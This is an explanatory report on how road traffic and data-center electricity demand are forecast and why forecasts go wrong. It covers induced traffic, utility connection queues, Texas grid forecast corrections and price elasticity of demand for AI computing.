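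The change in method lasted better than the change in policy. SACTRA's concepts are now part of the department's official appraisal guidance, as RAND notes, and planners normally let car traffic respond to a new road in their models. But they still treat total freight traffic as fixed. National Highways has defended this by arguing that commercial needs determine van and truck journeys, so a new road doesn't change them. Goodwin finds that hard to reconcile with reports that businesses supported a new crossing of the lower Thames because it would let them extend their markets. Planners may also leave out traffic from housing that a road is supposed to "unlock", because the local plan had already called for the houses.

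### The forecasts and what happened

Goodwin has compared the official national forecasts with actual traffic growth. The table shows some of his comparisons, for Great Britain until 1997 and for England afterward. The outcomes for 2025 are provisional.

| Forecast made in | Period | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1965–1995 | 182% | 183% |
| 1974 | 1974–1995 | 87% | 88% |
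| 1984 | 1982–1995 | 29% | 51% |
| 1989 | 1988–2025 | 83–142% | 44% |
| 1997 | 1996–2025 | 31–73% | 22% |
| 2008 | 2003–2025 | 24–40% | 11% |
| 2015 | 2015–2025 | 10–32% | 9% |

Goodwin also lists a 1980 forecast, and gives the actual growth in traffic as 22 percent between 1978 and 1995. That is consistent with growth of 51 percent from 1982 only if traffic fell by about a fifth between 1978 and 1982.

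Two of the six forecasts that Lord Avebury mocked in 1980, those of 1965 and 1974, had turned out almost exactly right by 1995 because traffic grew so fast after 1980. But every national forecast from 1989 on was too high, and even the lowest figure in the 1989 range was nearly double the actual growth. Officials had relied on Treasury forecasts of economic growth that proved too optimistic, and from the early 1990s each new generation of young people drove less than the one before.

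Forecasters can also keep using an assumption after it is out of date. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, describe how Danish forecasters treated the drop in traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s as a lasting trend. Traffic boomed instead, and within a decade the error in their road forecasts rose from 3 percent to 55 percent. The British forecast of 1984 was also too low. The 1989 forecast, made after several years of rapid growth, was far too high, perhaps because forecasters treated that growth as a lasting trend too.

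Overestimating external growth exaggerates the benefit of building roads, as does leaving out induced traffic. Goodwin thinks British road projects since 1989 have probably brought significantly smaller benefits than planners forecast.

The department now publishes a range of scenarios. In 2018 it conceded that road traffic demand was perhaps "more uncertain than ever" (quoted in Marsden 2021). Its 2022 projections for traffic growth in England and Wales between 2025 and 2060 range from 8 to 54 percent, according to TaxiPoint's *Road traffic in England and Wales could INCREASE by 54%*. In one official scenario, people's habits go on changing and traffic stays low, which greatly weakens the economic case for building a road. As far as Goodwin knows, no promoter has used that scenario in an application to build one.

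### Checking finished roads against the wrong number

When its forecasts for the 1980s proved too low, the department itself told SACTRA to correct for that error before attributing extra traffic to new roads. National Highways did not make the same correction when forecasts were too high, although doing so would have shown more induced traffic. The agency published only anonymous totals of the projects that did or did not show "signs" of induced traffic, and did not say how much there was. Matson and colleagues criticized the method in a 2006 report for two countryside organizations, but it remained in use for another eighteen years.

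The M1 evaluation, which uses the method National Highways adopted in 2024, covers stretches where the agency had opened an extra lane to traffic. For one stretch, the evaluators lowered the project's value-for-money rating from "high" to "low", mostly because drivers had saved less time than planners forecast. Even the lower rating does not count the delay that induced traffic causes to other drivers. Mobility Matters' *Computer Says Yes* reports that evaluators of the A5-M1 link, a new road, found smaller changes in traffic than planners had expected.

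### The officials' defense

Mawhinney argued in 1994 that SACTRA's report was consistent with his department's long-standing view that new roads generate few entirely new trips. That may well be true, but critics were complaining about traffic, which also grows when people make longer trips. Someone who starts driving to a shop ten miles away instead of one two miles away makes no new trip but drives five times as far.

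He also pointed out that fifteen years of economic growth had made many more places congested, so in more cases a new road might bring drawbacks as well as benefits. This is the officials' best argument, since a road that saves little time induces little traffic. But the ministry had found 5 to 25 percent more traffic on large projects in the 1960s, when the roads were much emptier. Officials also judged a motorway to be needed where existing roads would otherwise be badly congested, which is where induced traffic was most likely.

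The department also blamed low forecasts of economic growth for the extra traffic that SACTRA had found. According to Noland and Lem, SACTRA doubted this partly because officials had counted the traffic only a year after the roads opened and hadn't measured the total on alternative routes. The older roads that the new ones were supposed to relieve were also at least as busy as before. External growth could explain that too, and Noland and Lem conclude only that the forecasting procedures were weak.

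### Simple models

Ignoring induced traffic saves planners a great deal of work, since they can use one traffic forecast for the road network with and without the new road. Noland and Lem report an experiment by Rodier and colleagues, who ran a computer model of Sacramento, California, under different assumptions about what could change. With the setup most planners used, the model forecast that 10 percent more lane length would bring no extra driving by 2015. The forecast rose to about 4 percent more driving when drivers could choose new destinations, and to 8 percent when homes, jobs and buildings could also move. A modeler using the standard tools could therefore forecast no induced traffic without intending to mislead.

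Volker, Lee and Handy, of the University of California, Davis, found similar problems in real appraisals. In *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process*, they attribute much of the neglect to travel demand models. The models may handle changes in route and mode of transport well enough but miss much of the increase from longer and more frequent trips, according to Planetizen's *Failing to Account for Induced Traffic, Even When the Public Demands It* (2020). The alternative is to apply an elasticity from published research, but practitioners had doubts about that too. In a review for Caltrans, described in *Closing the Induced Vehicle Travel Gap Between Research and Practice*, they questioned whether the research applied to their projects, and there was confusion about how to use the elasticities.

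Planners in different countries left induced traffic out of their forecasts because it was hard to model. That difficulty doesn't explain why British officials dropped their allowance for it in the late 1970s, since the allowance was a crude percentage that any engineer could have added by hand.

### Advocacy for chosen roads

Including induced traffic would have greatly reduced the estimated benefits of new roads. Noland and Lem cite a parliamentary record from 1996 in which 5 to 10 percent more traffic cut the benefits of a road by 20 to nearly 40 percent. Officials who already believed in a road therefore had a good reason not to examine induced traffic closely.

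The strongest evidence that forecasters skew their numbers to get projects approved comes from railways. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast with actual first-year traffic on 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Forecasters overestimated rail passengers by an average of 106 percent, excluding two outliers. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but they were too low about as often as too high, and actual road traffic averaged 9.5 percent above the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that uncertainty could account for the road errors and that politics played a larger part in rail.

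But while a forecast of more passengers makes a railway look better, a free road looks best if the forecast shows heavy traffic without it and little extra traffic once it opens. The average shortfall of 9.5 percent is about what planners would get by leaving out the short-term induced traffic that Goodwin estimated in 1996. The Danish errors probably added to the shortfall, though, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The record therefore doesn't settle whether road planners were acting as advocates. The 1984 forecast is evidence against the idea that officials always chose the number that favored roads, because lower traffic growth weakens the case for building.

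### Who could object

The Bushell ruling removed one of the few chances for people outside the department to make its experts defend their methods under questioning. It can't have caused the omission, because officials had already decided to leave induced traffic out.

Evidence from California suggests that outside pressure matters. *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel from Highway Expansion* (Volker, Lee and Handy, 2021) examined the environmental reviews of five highway expansions. Two reviews did not mention induced travel. The other three gave estimates lower than the researchers' own, two of them by about a factor of ten. Only two reviews analyzed induced travel in detail, and both did so in response to comments, not in the original analysis. The researchers' estimates come from a calculator they built, which applies average elasticities for a whole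 area and may be wrong for a particular road. But such an error would not explain why agencies analyzed the subject in detail only in response to comments.

Britain's Department for Transport now requires promoters to consider uncertainty in their forecasts, although Goodwin thinks the ruling has left some disrespect for technical objections.

### Who employs the forecasters

Consultants run most of the large British traffic models, and most of these consultants work for the promoters of the roads. Outsiders often can't get access to the models, for commercial or policy reasons.

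In *Political Aspects of Forecasting*, a talk to American transport forecasters, Wachs (2009) gives an example of what clients reward. Consultants had forecast 202,000 daily riders for Miami's subway, which attracted 36,700. Los Angeles later hired the same firm for its own subway because of the firm's "track record of success", which meant that the Miami subway had been built. Wachs adds that nobody can check a forecast for a project that is never built, and that a forecast for a project that is built can be checked only after it has helped get the project approved.

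Few forecasters seem to be corrupt, however. The dissertation *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters* draws on interviews with 29 of them in the United States and Canada. Those most likely to introduce bias believed that their work had little influence on decisions. Some in this group were disillusioned and others were complacent, but both kinds made excuses to themselves.

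Investors who lose money on a toll road can sue. *Ethics and advocacy in forecasting revisited* (Bain, 2015) describes large lawsuits in Australia and the United States over forecasts that were too optimistic. On a free public road, the people who lose are drivers stuck in traffic, who have no contract with the forecaster. But British consultants were following the department's normal practice when they assumed no induced traffic, so their position better explains why few of them protested than where the assumption came from.

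### Where the money comes from

Wachs found that forecasters had overestimated ridership in 33 of the 35 American public transport projects he studied. They use the same kinds of models for highways, where, he says, cost overruns are rarer and less dramatic. He points to funding, since the federal government distributes highway money by formula, whereas cities have to compete for much of the public transport money, and an impressive forecast helps them win it.

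The formula may discourage inflated forecasts, but it doesn't discourage building. Noland and Lem note that the federal government paid 80 percent of the cost of state highway projects, which can bias a state toward a road it would not have paid for alone. They cite a proposal by Boarnet and Haughwout to make metropolitan areas spend their own money, in the hope that they would then choose better projects. In Britain the Treasury, which had to find the money, doubted the road program before the transport department did. (Utilities face their own version of this incentive when they earn a return on what they build.)

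California instead requires agencies to estimate the extra driving that a highway expansion will induce and to take steps to offset it, under a law passed in 2013 and in force since 2020. Lee, Volker and Handy (2025) examine how agencies are complying in five expansions in *Highway Expansions and Environmental Review*.

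## How data-center demand is forecast, and how the forecasts go wrong

Unlike road planners, who forecast the trips of millions of strangers, a utility forecasting data-center demand knows who most of its future customers are, because each has filed a request with a site, a size and a starting date. But developers ask for far more power than they will use, and the planner has to estimate from their requests how much power they will draw during a single hour of a summer afternoon several years away.

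### From a request to a forecast

The planner adds up the connection requests and discounts the total for projects that developers will not build. A ramp-up schedule then gives the share of a site's capacity in service each year as the operator adds servers. Next, the planner estimates how much of its connection a site will use at its busiest moment. Multiplying this maximum by the load factor gives the site's average draw, and from that its yearly energy use. To forecast peak demand, the planner instead multiplies the maximum by the share of it that the site draws when the whole system peaks, which may not be when the site is busiest.

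Suppose a utility has 3,000 MW of requests and wants to know how much they will add to peak demand in five years. The percentages in the table are invented, but a sensible planner could defend any of them.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection requests | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Share that developers build | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share in service after five years | 30% | 50% | 70% |
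| Site's maximum draw, as a share of its connection | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Draw at the system's peak, as a share of that maximum | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Addition to peak demand | 97 MW | 399 MW | 1,008 MW |

The high estimate is ten times the low one, although no share is more than 20 percentage points from its middle value. The errors multiply, so a planner who is slightly too optimistic at every step produces a forecast that is far too high.

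Meters on existing data centers show how much of their connections they use. A site that runs day and night will draw close to its maximum whenever the system peaks, unless it has agreed to cut back. The share of projects that developers will build is much harder to estimate. Planners can measure it only for projects whose starting dates have passed, and their developers applied earlier in the AI boom, when the queue was shorter.

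None of the steps separates external growth from induced demand. A developer may have applied only because it knew the utility had spare power, and the request looks the same either way.

### Speculative requests

A place in a utility's queue is valuable and has often cost little, so developers have reason to request a lot of power, early and in several places. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*, an article by the energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes developers who "queue shop" by applying to several utilities and withdrawing wherever the process turns out to be slow or expensive.

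Duplicates can also arise without anyone gaming the system. In an example from Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025), a company that wants a 200 MW site asks three developers for proposals, and each applies for a connection. The utility then has 600 MW of requests for a single project. It can look for duplicates in its own queue but usually can't see its neighbors' queues. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, nobody keeps a complete national inventory of American data centers and their electricity use.

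AEP Ohio, a utility, found that much of its data-center queue was not firm demand when it imposed stricter requirements on applicants in 2025 and the queue shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the 17 GW that left the queue may have moved to another utility, and some of the remaining 13 GW may still be speculative.

### Australia's 44 gigawatts

In the first half of 2025, network companies reported 44 GW of data-center requests to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which plans the national grid. Australia's existing data centers drew an average of 0.45 GW. Running nonstop, the requested projects would use nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centers did in 2024.

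AEMO hired Oxford Economics to forecast what would actually happen. The network companies judged that 14 GW of the requests were unlikely to go ahead. AEMO then applied its usual tests for large industrial customers, which cover a project's progress and the evidence behind it, and the analysts removed duplicates. These two steps cut another 22 GW, leaving 7.9 GW.

Because requests cover a site's highest peaks plus a margin, the analysts assumed that sites would draw an average of 48 percent of the capacity requested, or 3.8 GW of the 7.9 GW. They also took an estimate of the total electricity Australian data centers would need under one of AEMO's planning scenarios, and subtracted the 13 TWh a year that existing sites, which use 3.9 TWh, have room to grow to. That left 25 TWh a year for new sites, an average draw of 2.8 GW, which would require about 6 GW of new capacity at 48 percent use.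 Oxford Economics therefore called six of every seven megawatts requested "phantom demand".

The drop from 44 GW to 7.9 GW is the strongest part of the estimate because it rests on evidence about particular projects. But the screens remove projects that have too little evidence now, and the forecast runs to 2058. A developer without planning approval in 2025 could easily have a data center by 2035, so the screens are a better guide to the next few years than to the 2040s.

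The drop from 7.9 GW to 6 GW has a different basis. The scenario excludes the last 1.9 GW of projects because they exceed the demand it assumes, not because anyone found a reason to doubt them. If AI demand is higher than assumed, those projects return to the total.

The 2.8 GW is also an average, while a grid planner needs the peak. Oxford Economics puts data-center peaks at 25 to 33 percent, depending on the type of site. If that means above the average, the new sites would peak at about 3.5 to 3.7 GW. The analysts also assumed a slow ramp-up, with the largest cloud companies taking 15 years to fill a site and companies that rent out space taking nine. A site built for a single AI company may fill much faster.

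Amazon's cloud business, AWS, paid for the published briefing, though Oxford Economics describes the findings as its own. A large operator with real projects may benefit if planners give less weight to its speculative rivals.

### Counting chips and buildings

Other forecasters ignore the queue. They estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will deliver, or which buildings are going up, and work out the power needed to run them. In another invented example, companies install a million chips, each accounting for 1.5 kilowatts of its server's rated power, for a total of 1.5 GW. Cooling and other equipment might add a fifth, which makes 1.8 GW. If the equipment draws 70 percent of its rated power on average, average demand is about 1.3 GW. Costa Samaras of Carnegie Mellon University made the point that ratings overstate actual use at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Impact of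 Data Centers on the Grid* (2025). He cited analyses that found AI uses less power than the capacity of existing data centers suggests.

Forecasts based on chip orders avoid double counting, because a chip can run in only one place at a time. But the orders don't show which utility will have to power the chips, so the method works much better for a country or the world than for a single utility's area, which is where planners decide what to build.

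McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used records of chip orders and building projects kept by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. They concluded that more than 80 GW of data centers could open in the United States by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. Since 80 GW running nonstop would use only about 700 TWh a year, the higher figure makes sense only if the capacity is well above 80 GW or leaves out the power for cooling. At the 48 percent utilization from the Australian study, 80 GW would use less than 340 TWh a year.

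Market analysts expected less building and saw little need for more than 65 GW through 2030, according to a Grid Strategies report that Egan describes for the trade service Industrial Info Resources. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, concluded that the forecasts filed with the federal energy regulator overstated data-center growth by 40 percent, which would put them at about 90 GW.

The IEA also builds its projections from servers and their power use, but it adds limits on supply and publishes several scenarios. In its 2025 report, the scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. In November 2026, the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, which would raise the average power draw of the world's data centers by 59 GW from 2025.

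Many of these forecasts differ only because they measure different things or cover different areas and years. A connection request is for the most power a customer might ever want, installed capacity is the most the equipment could draw, and yearly energy depends on what it actually draws. But some of the disagreement is real. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) of SemiAnalysis expect more than 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027. Even at 48 percent use, that capacity would draw 24 GW, two-fifths of the growth the IEA projects over five years. Either SemiAnalysis expects too much of the next two years, or building will slow sharply before 2030, or the IEA's figure is too low. The IEA's figure allows for supply shortages, whereas SemiAnalysis has counted construction sites.

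### How Texas corrected its utilities' figures

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. It had just under 72 GW of large-load requests under study in late 2024 and over 200 GW eleven months later, according to Henry, in *Large Load Update*. By the spring of 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking requests for 445.8 GW by 2033. Projects that had submitted no studies made up 321 GW of that total, and ERCOT could observe only 5.9 GW actually connected. (That isn't a success rate, because most of the projects were not due yet.)

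Many of these requests went into the official forecast. According to ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025), the grid operator started from ordinary economic growth, electric vehicles and rooftop solar panels. It then added flexible large loads, large customers with contracts, and customers covered by "officer letters", in which a utility executive vouches for a customer who has not signed a contract. In April 2026 this method produced a forecast peak of 367.8 GW for 2032, more than four times the record at the time. According to Texas Scorecard, the large loads submitted by one utility, Oncor, rose from 5 GW in 2026 to 109.6 GW in 2032, which is more than the whole state had ever used at once.

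When ERCOT published the number, it warned that this was not a prediction of what developers would build, and its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he expected less growth. The forecast wasn't credible even for 2026, the year ERCOT made it. It put that year's peak at up to 112 GW, which ERCOT cut to between 90 and 98 GW, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). Reaching 112 GW would have meant exceeding the record of 85.5 GW by more than 26 GW in one summer.

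Demand did grow. ERCOT (2026) recorded a June peak of 82.8 GW, 5.4 GW above the previous June's. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, reports that weekly average peak loads then stayed above a 2023 record for six weeks starting in late July.

In May, ERCOT offered the state's Public Utility Commission two ways to correct the forecast in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). Under the first, ERCOT would take the computing projects scheduled in 2025 to be running by March 1, 2026, calculate the share that were, and apply this "realization rate" to the rest. Under the second, it would count only projects that qualified for "Batch Zero", the first round of a new process in which ERCOT studies many large connections together instead of one by one.

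ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and the commission chose it in June. The process sorts every project of 75 MW or more by how far it has advanced (ERCOT, 2026). "Base load" projects have completed their studies and get all the power they asked for. "Studied load" projects get as much as the new study shows the grid can reliably serve. ERCOT defers all other projects to a later round. The corrected forecast counts only the base load.

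The commissioners said this grounded planning in actual numbers, but estimates of those numbers varied widely. In June ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load, while the research firm Enverus expected 21.7 GW, according to Haubert (2026) in *ERCOT Large Load*. In late July ERCOT (2026) told state senators that about 205 GW was eligible on the basis of existing studies. That week it also told lawmakers that demand would double in six years, according to Cobler (2026) in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*. The official forecast in April had been that demand would quadruple.

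Both corrections have weaknesses. A realization rate is based on what developers did, the evidence data-center forecasting most lacks, but it applies the record of a small, early group of projects to a much larger queue. Batch Zero assesses projects individually, but it measures readiness on one date, so it will miss customers who apply in 2028 for power in 2031. Developers also have a strong reason to look ready, because qualifying secures a project's power.

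On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott halted all new data-center connections until ERCOT had audited the projects. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the delay could cost developers up to $15 billion. In its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT recommended holding back the forecast until it had verified the projects, since verified figures would be more accurate. Capstone's *This Year's Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* attributes the audit largely to Abbott's reelection campaign and gives mid-December as the date for the final report.

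Even a perfect list of real customers would not show how much power Texas will use, because some customers who want power in 2030 may not be able to draw any. Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking a connection to lack matching generation by 2030.

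PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, makes its own forecast, then reviews and adds the adjustments that utilities request for large loads. Errors in the forecast quickly affect prices, because PJM uses it to decide how much generating capacity to buy at auction. An analysis quoted by Energy Central attributed conditions in the capacity market almost entirely to data centers, including ones that exist only in forecasts. It called their effect "unique and unprecedented and uncertain" and questioned the meaning of an auction result that depends on such a forecast.

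### Forecasts that were too high

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8 percent of American electricity, and that computing would take half of the supply within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the assumptions and replaced them with measurements where they could. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. The corrections reduced the estimate of the internet's share to roughly 1 percent. A fuller count by the same laboratory later put all office and network equipment at about 2 percent.

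Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers already used, as well as how much they would use in the future. Koomey could refute them quickly because anyone can measure a computer's power use, but nobody can yet do that for a data center planned for 2032.

Later forecasters failed to anticipate gains in efficiency. *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues) recounts that the electricity use of the world's data centers doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose by 56 percent over the next five years, and then barely grew. Companies had learned to run many programs on one server, improved their cooling, and moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient sites. Researchers who predicted in 2015 that use would triple within a decade looked badly wrong a few years later. But if data centers used around 200 TWh in 2015, as later estimates suggest, the IEA's figure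 of 485 TWh for 2025 is well over double that. The researchers had missed both the flat years and the boom that followed, and the two errors partly canceled out.

Long before data centers, power planners made the same mistake as road forecasters by assuming that a recent trend would continue. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7 percent a year for two decades when forecasters there projected serious shortages by the 1980s. Utilities started building five nuclear plants and finished one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article. The oil shocks of the 1970s had ended the trend.

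### Forecasts that were too low

American electricity use has grown by more than 4 percent since late 2022, which is more than in the previous 15 years combined. Planners were used to flat demand and were slow to see how much data centers would add. Özgün and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that demand from American data centers would rise from 19 GW to 35 GW by 2030, an increase of 16 GW. In November 2026 Barkin and colleagues counted 33.8 GW of data-center capacity due to open in 2027 in only 20 states, about three-quarters of it already under construction. Even if those sites draw only half their capacity, they would add more demand in one year than the commission had expected data centers to add by 2030.

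SemiAnalysis has also revised its own forecasts upward. In early 2025 its data pointed to more than 80 GW of new American capacity by 2030. It now expects 62.2 GW in 2028 alone, which together with the 33.8 GW for 2027 makes 96 GW in two years. However, companies haven't started building most of the 2028 capacity.

Not every forecast was too low. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that the world's data centers would use 536 TWh in 2025, about a tenth more than the IEA's estimate for that year. The IEA has to estimate because many utilities don't publish how much electricity their data centers use, and until recently some didn't track it separately. Forecasters therefore have very little metered data to learn from. Texas could have measured a realization rate in 2026, but its regulator chose a different option.

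A forecast that is too low can leave a grid short of power. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had prepared for. This and other problems on the grid led operators to cut power to nearly half a million people. Data centers could cause a similar shortfall if they arrive faster than planners expect, though they did not cause this one.

### The 191 gigawatts at risk

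Candidates who had campaigned against data centers won across the United States in the November 2026 midterm elections (DCD, *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). Two weeks later the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the results put 191 GW of planned data-center capacity at new risk. Wilden reports that Texas, Ohio and Georgia account for much of that capacity (*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026).

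The 191 GW estimate measures how much planned capacity is exposed to political change, not how much developers will cancel. It is three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so it must include many projects that are years away or that developers would never have built. If Texas loses a project that existed only as a request, demand on its grid doesn't change. A planner who wants to know how much real demand the elections threaten therefore has to discount the estimate just like the queue, and with the same uncertainty.

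SemiAnalysis regards the 2027 capacity as largely locked in because so much of it is already under construction. It considers 2028 far less secure, with a long freeze in Texas the biggest single risk. Forecasts of data-center demand may therefore be fairly reliable for a year or so ahead, when the buildings are already going up. But a large gas power station takes about four years to plan and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. When a utility orders either one today, hardly any of the new data centers it would serve have broken ground.

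## Whether new computing capacity creates its own demand

A wider road attracts traffic because it shortens trips. New data centers and power lines could similarly attract more computing. When computing gets cheaper, customers use more. AI developers may also train larger models because they have the chips and expect their rivals to do the same. And a region with spare grid capacity can draw data centers that would otherwise have opened elsewhere, which raises that region's demand but may not raise the world's.

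### Cheaper computing

When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. If the extra use outweighs the saving, they call it the *Jevons paradox*, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

Suppose better chips and software cut both the price of an AI task and the energy it takes by 40 percent. Let *p* be the new price as a share of the old one, here 0.6, and let *ε* be the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. If *ε* is the same at every price, the number of tasks changes by a factor of *p*^(−*ε*). Energy per task changes by a factor of *p*, so total energy use changes by a factor of

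*p* × *p*^(−*ε*) = *p*^(1 − *ε*).

| Elasticity | Tasks (before = 100) | Total energy (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 185 | 111 |

The dividing line is 1 because the exponent is then zero, and the extra tasks exactly cancel the saving on each one, however large the price cut. Customers' total spending follows the same formula, so in this example energy use rises only if total spending does. According to *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), activity has to grow by *η*/(1 − *η*) to cancel a saving of *η*, which is 67 percent for a 40 percent saving.

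The price elasticity of demand needed to raise total energy use changes if price and energy per task fall by different proportions. Suppose a new chip halves the energy per task but cuts the price by only 10 percent, because most of the cost is the chip itself. Tasks would have to double to cancel the energy saving, which would take an elasticity of about 6.6. If companies instead cut prices by accepting lower profits, with no energy saving, any elasticity above zero raises energy use.

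In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) analyze Bitcoin miners who do useful computing in place of their usual calculations. If electricity makes up 80 percent of the cost of mining but 40 percent of the cost of the useful computing, total electricity use starts to rise at an elasticity more than twice as high as it would if electricity were the whole cost of both.

### Estimates of the elasticity

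Hull and Sattath found no estimate of how demand for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI, responds to price. The closest estimates are for cloud computing. Hull and Sattath cite *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, which reports an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013 for servers rented from Amazon's cloud business. The same study found that companies that bought or rented physical servers hardly responded to price. Many firms were still moving work from their own machines to the cloud in 2013, so part of the 1.2 probably reflects that move rather than an increase in computing.

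Newer estimates are lower. Hull and Sattath cite a 2026 study by Jin, Peng and Wang that estimated average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines (rented shares of a server). Only one category of large customers had an elasticity above 1, and only slightly. Hull and Sattath also cite a 2025 estimate by Brand and colleagues of about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between guaranteed machines and cheaper ones that the provider can take back.

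For AI models, the best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open-source model at different prices, so a higher price can't reflect a better model.

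The data contained 32,539 daily observations. A simple comparison across all models gave a price elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08, and also accounting for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11.

When one host cuts its price, it takes customers from the others, just as a widened road takes cars from a parallel one. The elasticity for the whole market leaves out this switching, so it must be smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions. The response to one host's price therefore doesn't show that cheaper AI raises total use by more than it saves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short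 run, but they leave the long run open because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model version on the same marketplace. They compared versions with different prices, controlling for ability, speed and developer. If expensive versions have advantages that tests don't measure, the true response to price is larger. Companies' prices also suggest a larger response, because a seller that would lose only 7 percent of its sales by charging 10 percent more would normally raise its price. But the 0.7 includes switching between versions, so it could still be too high for the market as a whole.

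Customers respond much more strongly to quality than to price. In the same estimates, a version one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the share of use. Achieving the same gain through price alone would require a cut of about 98 percent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall, though it found some evidence that people used very cheap models for far more tasks.

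Together, the newer estimates suggest that in the short run a fall in price raises AI use too little to offset the saving. The long run could be different, since Goodwin's estimates for roads roughly double between the short and the long term. If computing behaved the same way, a short-term elasticity of 0.6 would become 1.2, above the level of 1 at which added use fully offsets the saving.

### Prices, tokens and spending

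Zhang and colleagues found that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given level of ability and speed fell about 71 percent a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell only 17 percent a year because they kept moving to better models.

Demirer and colleagues report a much steeper fall in price, about a thousandfold in two years for a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A fall of 71 percent a year comes to only about twelvefold over two years. Demirer and colleagues track the cheapest model at a given level of capability, while Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the models customers use most. The figure from Zhang and colleagues is the better guide to how strongly usage might respond to price, since few people use the cheapest model.

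Spending rose even as prices fell. Revenue from models on the OpenRouter marketplace grew about twelvefold over the first year of a typical leading version, though OpenRouter grew faster than the largest AI developers did. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on direct access to AI models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion.

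An elasticity above 1 would make spending rise as prices fall, but so would growth in demand from causes other than price. If price alone had driven the growth in token use, the elasticity would be about 19 measured against the average price paid, or about 3 against the price adjusted for quality. Both are far above any estimate researchers have made from differences in price. Most of the growth must therefore have other causes, such as new abilities, new customers and the spread of agents that use many tokens for each job.

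New models sometimes increase total use and sometimes only replace older models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, the same month, and total use grew while other popular models lost little. However, Demirer and colleagues looked at only the 20 days before and after each release, and some customers who seemed new may have previously bought AI elsewhere.

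Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centers rose by 550 percent while their electricity use rose by about 6 percent, according to Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84 percent. If the price of computing had fallen by the same amount and nothing else had raised demand, the price elasticity of demand would have been almost exactly 1. Smartphones and streaming video also raised demand, so the elasticity was probably lower.

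Wiesner and colleagues doubt that this balance will return. Demand for search or video levels off when people run out of time for them, but a model that reasons in steps can keep improving its answer with more computing. They argue that developers would use up even a tenfold gain in hardware and a thousandfold gain in software on deeper reasoning and wider use.

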